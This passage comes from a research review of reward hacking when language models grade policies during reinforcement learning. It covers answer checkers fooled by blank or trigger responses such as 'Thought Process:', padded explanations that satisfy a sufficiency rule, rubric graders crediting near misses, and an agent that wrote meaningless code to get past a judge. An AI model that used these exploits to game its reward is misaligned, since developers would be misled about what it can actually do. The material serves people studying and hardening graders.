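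Huang and colleagues expect stronger policies to be more dangerous because they can find weaknesses that weaker policies miss. Li and colleagues' comparison suggests an opposite effect, since a policy that solves more problems gains less from a trigger. Both effects could be real, but these three studies can't show which is stronger in larger models, because every policy trained against an answer checker came from the Qwen family and had at most 7 billion parameters. Giving a stronger policy harder questions also removes much of the protection that comes from its higher solve rate.

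Li and colleagues also trained with General-Verifier as the reward, and all five runs collapsed. The policy learned to write solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the checker made up the missing answer in its own reasoning and approved it. These solutions are harder to detect than empty responses because they contain real mathematical text, so a filter for blanks would miss them. The exploit also suggests that the checker received the policy's working as well as its final answer. Ma and colleagues' penalty for failed extraction would probably have stopped it.

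### Why other checkers held

In the run that checked answers with rules alone, the policy had little to exploit, and Huang and colleagues found that the training reward stayed close to the oracle reward throughout. The training reward should be slightly lower, because the rules miss about 6% of correct responses on DeepScaleR. If half of the responses were correct, that would lower the training reward by about 0.03.

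The run with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter fallback is harder to explain. This model accepted more than a fifth of the symbols and random strings in the static probes, yet the policy never exploited it, and the run gave the best average score on DeepScaleR. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the checker, but the same policy found both exploits on the same questions when the fallback was the fine-tuned version. Random characters should have worked better against the untrained version, since fine-tuning had halved their acceptance rate.

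The prompt could explain part of the difference. In the accuracy tests, only the untrained model's prompt left out the question and told the model to reject nonsense. If Huang and colleagues used the same prompts during training, the untrained checker had two protections that the fine-tuned one lacked. Leaving out the question helped in Zhao and colleagues' probe, though with larger models. Neither group tested this explanation for Huang and colleagues' run.

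The incentive to exploit the checker may also have been too small. Later in training, about half of the responses to DeepScaleR questions earned a reward, so a symbol that works 24% of the time earns less reward than an honest attempt on an average question. By the same reasoning, the fine-tuned checker, which accepted symbols 29.5% of the time, should not have been exploited. However, these rates average over several symbols, and a policy needs only the one that works best. They also average over questions, and an honest attempt earns almost nothing on the hardest ones.

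Chance could also explain why the fine-tuned checker was exploited and the untrained one was not. Li and colleagues kept the policy, judge and data the same, and half of their MATH runs collapsed. Huang and colleagues report only one run for each combination of checker and dataset. If a setup leads to exploitation with probability q, a single run stays clean with probability 1 − q. One clean run therefore rules out only values of q above 95%, at the usual 5% significance level. Three clean runs would rule out values above 63%, and ten would rule out values above 26%. The fine-tuned checker failed in all three runs, but the untrained one has only one clean run, so the evidence that the untrained checker is safer is weak.

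The case for xVerify is stronger because its static results and its training run agree. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted fewer than 1% of the responses in Huang and colleagues' probe. As the fallback on DeepScaleR, it gave these results:

| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | Gap | AIME24 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 | 6.9 |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 | 15.2 |
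| 350 | 0.5338 | 0.5303 | 0.0035 | 17.2 |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 | 19.3 |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0029 | 21.7 |

The checker may make more mistakes than a gap of 0.0035 suggests, because false negatives can offset false positives. In static tests on DeepScaleR, the combination of rules and xVerify rejected 2.3% of correct responses. If the same rate applied at step 350, when 53% of responses were correct, false negatives would have lowered the training reward by about 0.012. False positives would then have raised it by about 0.016, which would mean the pipeline accepted roughly 3% of wrong responses. The gap's steadiness is more reassuring than its size, because an exploit would have made the gap grow. Still, the run went only 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned checker failed.

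Huang and colleagues used General-Verifier as a fallback to rules on three datasets and got higher scores than with rules alone on all three. They reported exploitation only of their own fine-tuned checker. Li and colleagues used General-Verifier as the reward in five runs, and the policy exploited it in all of them. Compared with those runs, Huang and colleagues' policy was 14 times larger, their rules had already rewarded most correct answers, and their checker read an extracted answer. Any of these differences could explain the results, so a developer who reads that a checker is "safe" or "hackable" also needs to know how the pipeline used it.

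Omni-Judge is the clearest case of a judge with a weakness that a policy never found. The strings from Li and colleagues' automated search fooled it on 99.4% of MATH questions, but the 0.5-billion-parameter policy they trained against it did not collapse. The policy never discovered the strings that worked, most of which imitated the special markers of a chat format. Empty responses, which the same policy readily produced against Qwen3-30B, had almost never fooled Omni-Judge in Li and colleagues' probes.

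### A judge with a narrower task, and a program that the policy exploited

The oracles described so far can all make mistakes. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task with an exact oracle. The task uses "gates", lists of rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. The policy has to explain a gate's decision by naming the features that mattered. Because a gate has only 124,416 possible inputs, a program can check them all to find which features are enough to determine the decision. The true reward combines precision, the share of the named features that matter, with recall, the share of a minimal sufficient set that the explanation names. It subtracts points for excessive length or a wrong decision.

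In one run, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, supplied part of the reward. It only identified which features the explanation named, and a formula then calculated the score. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had already learned the task from examples. Over 150 steps, its true score on new gates rose from 0.731 to 0.865. Two runs with the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905, so using the judge did no measurable harm in this single run.

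Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the policy to exploit this judge, because it overrated the first explanations, giving them 0.884 on average when they deserved 0.731. Their test on prepared explanations predicted otherwise. The judge's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, was only 9.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Group-based training uses only score differences within a group, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the update. The judge's narrow task probably helped too, because a blank explanation names no features and so gets no credit unless the judge invents some.

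A program in the same study did worse than the judge. It rewarded an explanation if the named features were enough to determine the decision, but did not check whether all of them were needed. Naming every feature satisfies this rule, and the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one example from late in training, it named eight features when only three determined the decision. The program scored the final policy at 0.940 on new gates, but the policy's true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A second run ended with a true score of 0.639. A program that measured only recall led to the same behaviour, with a reported score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

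These programs contain no learned component, so a policy can exploit a deterministic reward when the rule measures the wrong thing. The padding also appeared in repeats of the experiment with different software and models. Training with the sufficiency rule gave lower true scores than training with the exact reward in all ten repeats, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven. The difference ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment.

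Arunkumar and colleagues summarised their first set of runs with the formula

damage ≈ β s u,

where damage is the true reward lost compared with exact training, s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which the rewards within a group differ. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For Claude Haiku, which underrated the prepared explanations, this gives a loss of about 0.06, and the observed loss was below 0.01. In the repeats, the two constants dropped to 0.57 and 0.18, so only the ordering held up.

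A selection error also depends on which explanations the test includes. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded ones, so they found the sufficiency rule's weakness before training. A similar test of an answer checker would miss the "Thought Process:" exploit if every wrong response in the test contained a plausible answer.

### How large the gaps were

The table compares the training reward with the oracle reward in the main runs. Some studies report the gap only as a curve, so their entries describe the curve's shape.

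| Run | Checker and role | Oracle | Onset | Training reward minus oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B, judging every response | None; the responses contain no answers | Abrupt fall in response length | About 0.9 after training |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR | Fine-tuned 1.5-billion model, fallback | GPT-4o | About step 450 | Small, then rising sharply |
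| Huang and colleagues, WebInstruct-Verified | The same fallback | GPT-4o | About step 200 | Up to about 0.2 |
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Qwen3-30B, judging every response | Answer-matching program | About step 200 on MATH | At most 0.08, averaged over all responses |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Sufficiency rule, a program | Exact | Within the first 50 steps | 0.27 on new gates |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR | Rules only | GPT-4o | None | Small throughout |
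| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR | Untrained 1.5-billion model, fallback | GPT-4o | None | Small throughout |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepScaleR | xVerify, 3 billion, fallback | GPT-4o | None | 0.001 to 0.004 |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Claude Haiku, identifying named features | Exact | None | 0.04 in a small test during training |

Most of Li and colleagues' runs had few false positives, but a few had thousands, which the average does not show. The average is an upper limit because false negatives would reduce the gap.

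GPT-4o may also have understated the gaps in Huang and colleagues' runs. In Zhao and colleagues' probe, it accepted "Thought process:" on 21% to 29% of questions outside mathematics. If GPT-4o had been the oracle for Zhao and colleagues' collapsed policy, it might have measured an accuracy of about a quarter, when the true figure was below 1%. The gap would have shrunk from 0.9 to roughly 0.65, which would still have been obvious. A weakness that the checker and the oracle shared completely would produce no gap.

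### Comparison with preference reward models

In Gao and colleagues' experiments with preference reward models, the gold score peaked and then declined along a smooth curve. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the training and oracle rewards agreed for hundreds of steps and then separated quickly. A preference model makes many small errors of judgement, and a policy can gain a little undeserved reward from each of them from the start. A trigger earns either the full reward or nothing, and it affects the average only once the policy writes it often.

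Steady growth can look sudden. Suppose the odds of a trigger response increase by the same factor at every step. The trigger then takes about as long to go from 0.01% to 1% of responses as it takes to go from 1% to 50%. During the first period, it raises the average reward by less than 0.01, which is hard to see among the usual fluctuations. During the second, it grows to half of all responses. The policy may therefore have been learning the exploit well before step 450.

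The two kinds of curve also have different horizontal axes. Gao and colleagues plotted scores against the square root of the KL divergence, while the others used training steps. In Zhao and colleagues' run, the KL divergence surged as the responses collapsed, so the collapse would look more gradual on Gao and colleagues' axis. The padding that Arunkumar and colleagues observed also developed more gradually, because a policy can add one unnecessary feature at a time and gain a little from each. The contrast is therefore partly between partial-credit and all-or-nothing rewards, and only partly between preference models and answer checkers.

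Most of the checker exploits were easy to see for anyone who read the responses, because an output such as "{" is obviously not a solution. Text that an overoptimized preference model rewards, by comparison, can still look like a reasonable answer. Some exploits also showed up in simple statistics, such as the fall in response length in Zhao and colleagues' run and the surge in training reward in Huang and colleagues', though a developer who looks only at the reward might mistake that surge for a breakthrough. The padded explanations were harder to notice. They became slightly shorter in words, and when Arunkumar and colleagues tested the model on real access policies absent from its training, it got the highest combined score of all the trained versions because naming nearly every feature raised its recall.

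A developer who notices either kind of damage can undo it by returning to an earlier checkpoint, if one was saved. Continuing the same run is less promising when a trigger works on nearly every question, because a group of responses that all earn the full reward produces no update. The oracle reward in Huang and colleagues' DeepScaleR run was still falling near the end. Neither they nor Zhao and colleagues tried to retrain a collapsed policy with a sound checker, which would show whether the policy had lost its mathematical ability or only stopped using it.

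## Graders for free-form answers, rubrics and agent tasks

An answer checker compares a final answer with a short reference, so anyone can see that a lone colon is a false positive. Many tasks have no short reference. A medical question has many acceptable answers, and an assistant that has to email a landlord can word the message in countless ways. To train on such tasks, developers give a language model a weaker reference and let it decide more of the reward. Designs vary, but these are typical:

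| Reference | What the grader reads | What it outputs | How the output becomes a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short fact | Question, reference and answer | Correct, incorrect or not attempted | 1 for correct, 0 otherwise |
| A long reference text | Question, reference text and response | Match or no match, or the probability of a match | The verdict or the probability |
| A rubric | Prompt, response and list of criteria | Met or not met, for each criterion | Weighted share of the points |
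| An agent's expected actions | Task, expected text and the agent's text | Equivalent or not, for each text | 1 if every check passes, 0 otherwise |

### Facts and reference texts

In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on 10,000 factual questions and 10,000 mathematics problems. GPT-4o judged the factual answers using the grading instructions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

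The instructions cover cases that a plain equivalence check would leave open. An answer may hedge or misspell a name, but it must include the important information in the reference and contradict none of it. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's two daughters, an answer that adds a third name is incorrect. For a reference of "120k", 115k is correct and 113k is not, because only 115k rounds to 120k. But another example in the same instructions accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres, which the rounding rule would reject. So even for short facts, the grader has to make judgements that its instructions don't fully settle.

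The "not attempted" category gives the grader an obvious verdict for a blank response, whereas the judges in Zhao and colleagues' probe had to choose between yes and no. This difference may matter because Mao and colleagues' policy answered only 19% of SimpleQA questions correctly before training. In the probe, GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" more than 19% of the time outside mathematics, so the phrase could have earned reward more often than real attempts to answer. Mao and colleagues report no collapse into such phrases, but they didn't test the judge with them.

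Mao and colleagues warn of a different exploit, in which a less capable judge may mark very long wrong answers as correct, which would mislead the policy during training. They give no measurements and don't explain how this would happen. Perhaps a long answer mentions several candidates and the judge gives credit when one of them matches, although the instructions forbid it. The policy they trained proposed and revised several answers in its reasoning, so it matters which part of the response the judge reads. When they evaluated reasoning models on SimpleQA, they gave the judge only the closing summary.

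Their training method, which starts some responses with the opening words of a direct answer, raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 18.9% to 28.3%. GPT-4o judged both that benchmark and the training responses. On AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged, accuracy rose only from 16.1% to 18.6%. The two benchmarks contain different questions, so the smaller gain is weak evidence that the policy had learned to produce answers that GPT-4o in particular would accept.

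When the reference is a paragraph, even a correct response will rarely match all of it, so the grader has to decide which parts matter. Su and colleagues therefore used their checker's probability of a match as partial credit. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on general questions that shows how hard the task is. It measured how often a verifier scored a random correct response above a random wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. A model-based verifier reached 0.69 and a rule-based one 0.61. A score computed from the probability the policy gave to the reference reached about 0.90, although such scores are too low for correct paraphrases.

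### One rubric and one wrong credit

A rubric splits the judgement into many small ones. Each prompt has its own list of criteria with weights, and the grader decides whether the response meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the formula

R = (Σ w g over positive weights + Σ |w| (1 − g) over negative weights) / Σ |w|.

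Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes something undesirable, so the response earns those points by avoiding it. The reward lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a small burn, and the response says to hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes and not to use ice. An invented rubric for this question could look like this:

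| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water for about 20 minutes | 4 | Met | Met |
| Advises against ice and explains that ice can damage the skin | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | Not met | Not met |
| Recommends butter or oil | −1 | Not met | Not met |

The response earns 4 points for the water and 1 for not recommending butter, so the correct reward is 5/10, or 0.5. The grader wrongly awards 3 points for the missing explanation about ice, which raises the reward to 0.8. In general, wrongly crediting a criterion raises the reward by that criterion's share of the total weight.

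GRPO can give a response with a grading error of 0.3 the same advantage as one that wrongly earns a full point for a colon. If all eight responses in a group would earn 0.5 but the grader gives one of them 0.3 too much, dividing by the standard deviation gives that response an advantage of +2.65. An error of 0.1 would have the same effect. In practice, rewards within a group differ for other reasons too, which reduces the effect of one mistake.

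A response that does explain the danger of ice also earns 0.8, so the wrong credit removes the incentive in training to include the explanation.

### Training with a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how such mistakes add up during training. They used medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection whose rubrics were generated automatically. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 16 responses per prompt. In each field, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other settings the same. The grader received the whole rubric in one prompt and returned an explanation and a verdict for every criterion.

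A panel of three newer models that were not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses with the same rubrics. A criterion counted towards the reference score only if all three models marked it as met. Only the grader differed, so any difference between the training reward and the reference score comes from the grader.

To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 steps for criteria that the training grader credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. They did not count a credit as wrong if only two members rejected it, so the shares are conservative relative to the panel.

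Before the main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues established a baseline by comparing the graders' verdicts on the untrained policy's responses with the panel's majority verdicts. In the medical data, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria, wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8%. These figures sum to 100%, so the errors are shares of all criteria rather than the rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. If about 30% of the criteria deserved credit, roughly what the panel's early scores suggest, the grader wrongly credited about 15% of the unmet ones, and 31% of its credits were wrong. The third column below repeats this estimate for each run.

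| Grader and field | Agreement with panel | Estimated share of credits wrong before training | Share of new credits wrong during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 31% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 44% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 17% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

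New credits were only slightly less reliable than old ones with the strong grader, but with the weak grader they were less reliable from the start and got worse. The share of new credits that were wrong probably rose both because wrong credits became more common and because genuine improvements became rarer, since the number of wrong credits grew and the reference score stopped improving.

The policy still improved when trained with the weak grader. In the medical run, the reference score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, still well above its starting value. The training reward did not reflect this decline and was at or near its highest value at the end of the run. This pattern is much closer to the rise and slow decline that Gao and colleagues found with preference reward models than to the sudden collapses caused by answer checkers.

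Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies reached higher reference scores, but the share of wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so a more capable policy did not protect against the weak grader, at least up to 32 billion parameters. All four runs with GPT-4o-mini showed the rise, and neither run with GPT-OSS-120B did. With only one run per configuration, the two clean runs are not enough to show that the strong grader is reliably safe.

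As an outside check, they tested the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training grader nor a panel member, applied the rubrics.

| Step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
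| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain, based on the scores Mahmoud and colleagues published, although they report the loss as a quarter. The other policy kept almost all of its gain.

The panel consists of language models, so "wrong" here means that three other models disagreed. On a separate set of responses labeled by medical and science experts, the panel members had macro-F1 scores (the average of a grader's F1 for met and unmet criteria) of 79 to 81. The strong grader did about as well, scoring 80 in both fields, and the weak one was only slightly lower, at 76 and 75. The panel members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria. Agreement and macro-F1 are different measures, but these results suggest that the models' judgments are closer to each other's than to the experts'. The experiment cannot detect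 errors that all the models share.

### Partial answers that earn full credit

Most of the wrongly credited responses came close to meeting the criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training grader had erred in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion, as with the unexplained warning about ice. In another 34.6%, the grader credited something the response had only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29.4%, the response was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim the criterion required.

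The grading prompt told the models to credit a compound criterion only if the response met all of it, so graders broke an explicit instruction when they made the first group of errors, much as judges did when they accepted blanks. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy wrote more and more text that roughly fitted the criteria, rather than specialising in one trick. The sorting of errors is uncertain because GPT-5.4 was also a panel member and its prompt assumed that the grader had been at fault.

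A blank response would earn little under these rubrics, even from a lenient grader. Each prompt has about 26 criteria, so a typical criterion is worth around 4% of the reward, and a blank would have to be credited on many of them to score well. It would deserve credit only on criteria for avoiding something, such as making false statements, and these carry 8.6% of the weight. An honest attempt by the untrained policy earned about a quarter of the points. However, the grader judged all the criteria in one call, so a phrase that misled it could have affected every verdict at once. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test blanks or fixed phrases on their graders, but they cite earlier work in which policies trained on rubrics wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader, which is closer to a trigger.

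The two kinds of exploit also look different to a developer. Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed into very short responses, while responses in the medical runs that used rubrics became 4.1 times as long with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. An alarm for short responses or a quick look at a few outputs would miss the second kind, because the responses are long and address the question. To find the error, a developer would have to compare a response with a long list of criteria.

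When every answer in a group is a blank that the grader accepts, the rewards are equal and the policy isn't updated. With 26 weighted criteria, however, the rewards in a group rarely tie, so the policy can keep gaining a little from each additional near miss.

### When the rubric is incomplete

Even a perfect grader can reward bad responses if the rubric leaves something out. The gap between reward and quality has two parts:

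training reward − quality = (training reward − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − quality).

The first bracket is the grader's error, which the panel estimates. The second is the rubric's error, which a better grader cannot reduce. The equation separates these two causes of error but isn't meant to be calculated, because quality has no agreed numerical scale.

To look for the second kind of error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the final policy from the strong medical run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated the responses on several qualities from 1 to 7:

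| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

One possible explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Such criteria made up 90.2% of the weight. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should mention but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about avoiding errors and unwanted content went from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any medical answer.

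A result from Mahmoud and colleagues also supports this reading. Putting the medical rubric into the untrained model's prompt raised its reference score from 0.25 to 0.75, so the model could already satisfy most criteria when given them. Much of the training reward therefore comes from predicting which items a rubric is likely to contain, and a longer answer can cover more of those items.

Ratings without the rubric fell in all four runs, but by less with the strong grader. GPT-5.4's overall rating dropped by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one in medicine, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science.

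The preference for the untrained model depends partly on the instructions for judging without a rubric. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counts false claims, so a response with twice as many claims and the same error rate scores lower. That seems to be part of what happened. Responses that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of incorrect claims hardly changed. The number of false claims may matter more to a patient than the error rate, but a judge with different instructions might have given more weight to completeness. No people compared the responses.

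HealthBench scores could not have revealed this problem, because they also come from rubrics. They rose by almost half for the strong medical run. Yet when the panel models judged the HealthBench responses without a rubric, they again preferred the untrained model more often, and the overall rating fell by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller drop to HealthBench's better balance, since 22.5% of its weight is on avoiding errors and unwanted content. That can't be the direct cause, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them. A likelier reason seems to be that responses grew less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length.

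The kind of error in a rubric also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which reversing the meaning of the rubrics cut the trained policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while removing criteria lowered it gradually. In another study, a policy trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for one trained with rubrics written from a reference. A weaker reference thus affects the reward both when someone writes the criteria and when the grader applies them.

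### An agent that answered in code

In agent tasks, some of the grading can again use exact rules, because software records what the agent did. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta that simulates a smartphone with email, calendar, shopping and other apps. People wrote the tasks and annotated the actions that solve them, such as sending a certain message or booking a ride. The agent may read anything, and the verifier examines only actions that change something.

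The grader first checks that the agent used the same tools the same number of times as in the annotated solution. It then tries to match each expected action to one of the agent's. Exact rules compare details such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model compares flexible text such as the body of a message. The model receives the task and both texts, and judges whether the texts are equivalent. Other rules check the order of the actions and, where the task specifies a time, whether the agent acted no more than 5 seconds before or 25 seconds after it. The agent succeeds only if everything matches.

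On 450 human-labelled runs, this verifier had 99% precision and 95% recall with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the language model. The same model without the rules, given the full list of actions and requirements, had only 53% precision, so nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures. The rules prevented most of these false positives.

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, an agent learned to exploit the language model's judgement in search tasks. The only expected action in these tasks is a message to the user with the answer. The rules on tool count and order of actions are therefore easy to satisfy, and the reward depends on how the model judges that message. The agent began filling its messages with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. When asked which contact appeared most often in the user's calendar, it said it had found the answer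 and then wrote a long tangle of nested "if" and "else" statements. The judge accepted this message even though it never named a contact.

Requiring every check to pass should make such a trick less effective in longer tasks. If the trick passes a single text comparison 80% of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it passes all five in a set of five only 33% of the time. A search task has only one comparison, so it lacks this protection. A rubric also lacks it because points are summed, so each criterion the grader wrongly marks as met adds to the score, even if all the other verdicts are correct.

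Like an empty answer, the message in this exploit contained no useful information, and a person would have rejected it immediately. But it was long and seemed to be about the task, so a filter for missing answers would have let it through. Froger and colleagues fixed this by having the language model also check the message's style, using the same check for every task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further ones in follow-up experiments, but they don't say how often the agent had succeeded with it or how long the later runs lasted. The 99% precision doesn't show how reliable the verifier is during training either, because those 450 runs came from agents working on the benchmark, not from a policy trained against the verifier.

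Gupta and Joshi write that there are no training studies of verification for agents yet and that the evidence comes from audits.

### Reasoning models as graders

A natural response to these failures is to use a grader that reasons for longer. The rubric experiments offer some evidence that this helps, since the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is a reasoning model and GPT-4o-mini is not. However, the two models also differ in many other ways.

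Gupta and Joshi describe a study that directly compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges. Policies exploited the non-reasoning judges at every size tested. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with those judges and with the more trusted "gold" judge, but they had learned to write responses that fooled both. One of these policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of another model.

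This failure is more serious than accepting a blank answer, because when both judges share a weakness, there is no clear gap between their scores for a developer to notice. A better training judge may make this more likely, because it removes the exploits that work only on weak judges and leaves those that work on strong ones.

Policies do not learn to exploit every weakness in a judge. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers built eight biases into judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to find. A preference for thorough-looking answers is closely related to the task, since a policy trained to answer well will produce such text anyway, whereas it would produce a lone colon only by chance.

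A second judge with the same instructions is therefore a limited safeguard for free-form tasks. In the strong rubric runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the three-model panel largely agreed with the training reward when it used the rubric. The same models found the answers longer and less accurate only when they judged without it.

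## Model graders in developers' published training recipes

Most of the experiments so far come from researchers studying graders. Developers who train models for release also describe, in their technical reports, which parts of the reward they left to a program and which to a model. Textbook accounts make this division sound simple. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the "absence of reward model error" as the key advantage of RLVR, because a deterministic verifier computes the reward. The only exception it gives is a response that passes the check without being correct, for instance because a program's test cases are weak.

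Some published recipes fit that description. In others, a language model computes the reward for questions that the developers themselves call verifiable.

### Filtering, evaluating and rewarding

A report may mention a "model-based verifier" without making clear how the developers used its verdicts. Developers can use verdicts to choose responses for a fine-tuning set, calculate a benchmark score, or set rewards, and a wrong verdict has different consequences in each case.

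The effect of a grading error depends on how developers use the grader's verdicts. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses to hard questions, of which 100 are correct, one is just a colon, and the rest are ordinary wrong answers. The grader accepts the correct responses and the colon. If developers use the verdicts to filter training data, they fine-tune the policy on the 101 accepted responses. Filtering raises the share of colons from 0.1% of the responses to about 1% of the training set, but no further, and developers can search the set for suspiciously short responses before training. If the verdicts are rewards, the updated policy writes the next batch, and colons can keep becoming more common as long as they earn more reward than real attempts to answer. If the grader is used only for evaluation, the policy scores 10.1% instead of 10.0%, and the error doesn't affect the final weights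 unless developers use the score to choose between checkpoints.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes using a model grader to filter training data. Partway through the pipeline, DeepSeek's researchers sampled several responses to each question and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in total, for supervised fine-tuning. For some questions, DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model, compared the response with the stored answer. The example prompt they published defines a correct answer as one with no errors or omissions in its reasoning or conclusion, and an incorrect answer as one with major errors. An answer with a minor error fits neither definition, so the grader may judge such answers inconsistently, but this does little harm in a filter.

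DeepSeek-V3's judgements also reached the policy indirectly, through the preference reward model for helpfulness. The researchers trained this reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, with DeepSeek-V3 rather than people choosing the better response in each pair. DeepSeek-V3 compared every pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. They also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses.

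### Recipes that left mathematics and code to programs

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek's researchers used only rule-based rewards. NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes an even simpler recipe. A program uses the symbolic algebra library SymPy to compare the boxed answer with the reference answer, with no reward for format and no penalty for length. Code earns the reward only if it passes every test within the time limit.

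NVIDIA's team specified the exact versions of the software libraries, calling the configuration crucial for judging symbolic equivalence. Xin's audit, in which two settings of one library often gave different results, supports that caution. NVIDIA's team also found that, with 64 parallel workers, checking 1,024 mathematics answers took about 3.9 seconds, while checking 1,024 programs took about 552 seconds, roughly 140 times as long. At that speed, the mathematics checker could grade a batch of 8,192 responses, the size used in Huang and colleagues' runs, in about half a minute.

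Mistral's recipe for *Magistral* (2025) checks a response's format before grading anything else. The response must contain exactly one marked section of reasoning, placed at the start. A mathematics response must also put its final answer in a box, and a programming response must include a code block. A response that breaks any of these rules gets 0 and is not graded further. A response that follows them all gets 0.1 and proceeds to checks for correctness, length and language consistency.

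Such a gate would also keep blank responses away from a model-based checker, though not a random string inside the answer box.

### ByteDance's two verifiers

*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes how ByteDance's Seed team trained a reasoning model with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active at a time. A language model was central to the team's verifiable rewards, judging whether answers to about 100,000 problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry were correct. Programs graded two kinds of task that the team called verifiable: code, which had to pass unit tests and a checker script, and 22 types of logic puzzle.

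The team first removed unclear questions and those that an earlier ByteDance model solved on every attempt. To find faulty reference answers, it had strong reasoning models answer the remaining questions. When the models mostly agreed with one another but disagreed with the reference, human experts checked the reference. The team also turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, which made guessing harder, and altered some mathematics problems so that the answer would be a whole number. Comparing whole numbers rarely requires a model, so this change left the grader fewer difficult comparisons to make.

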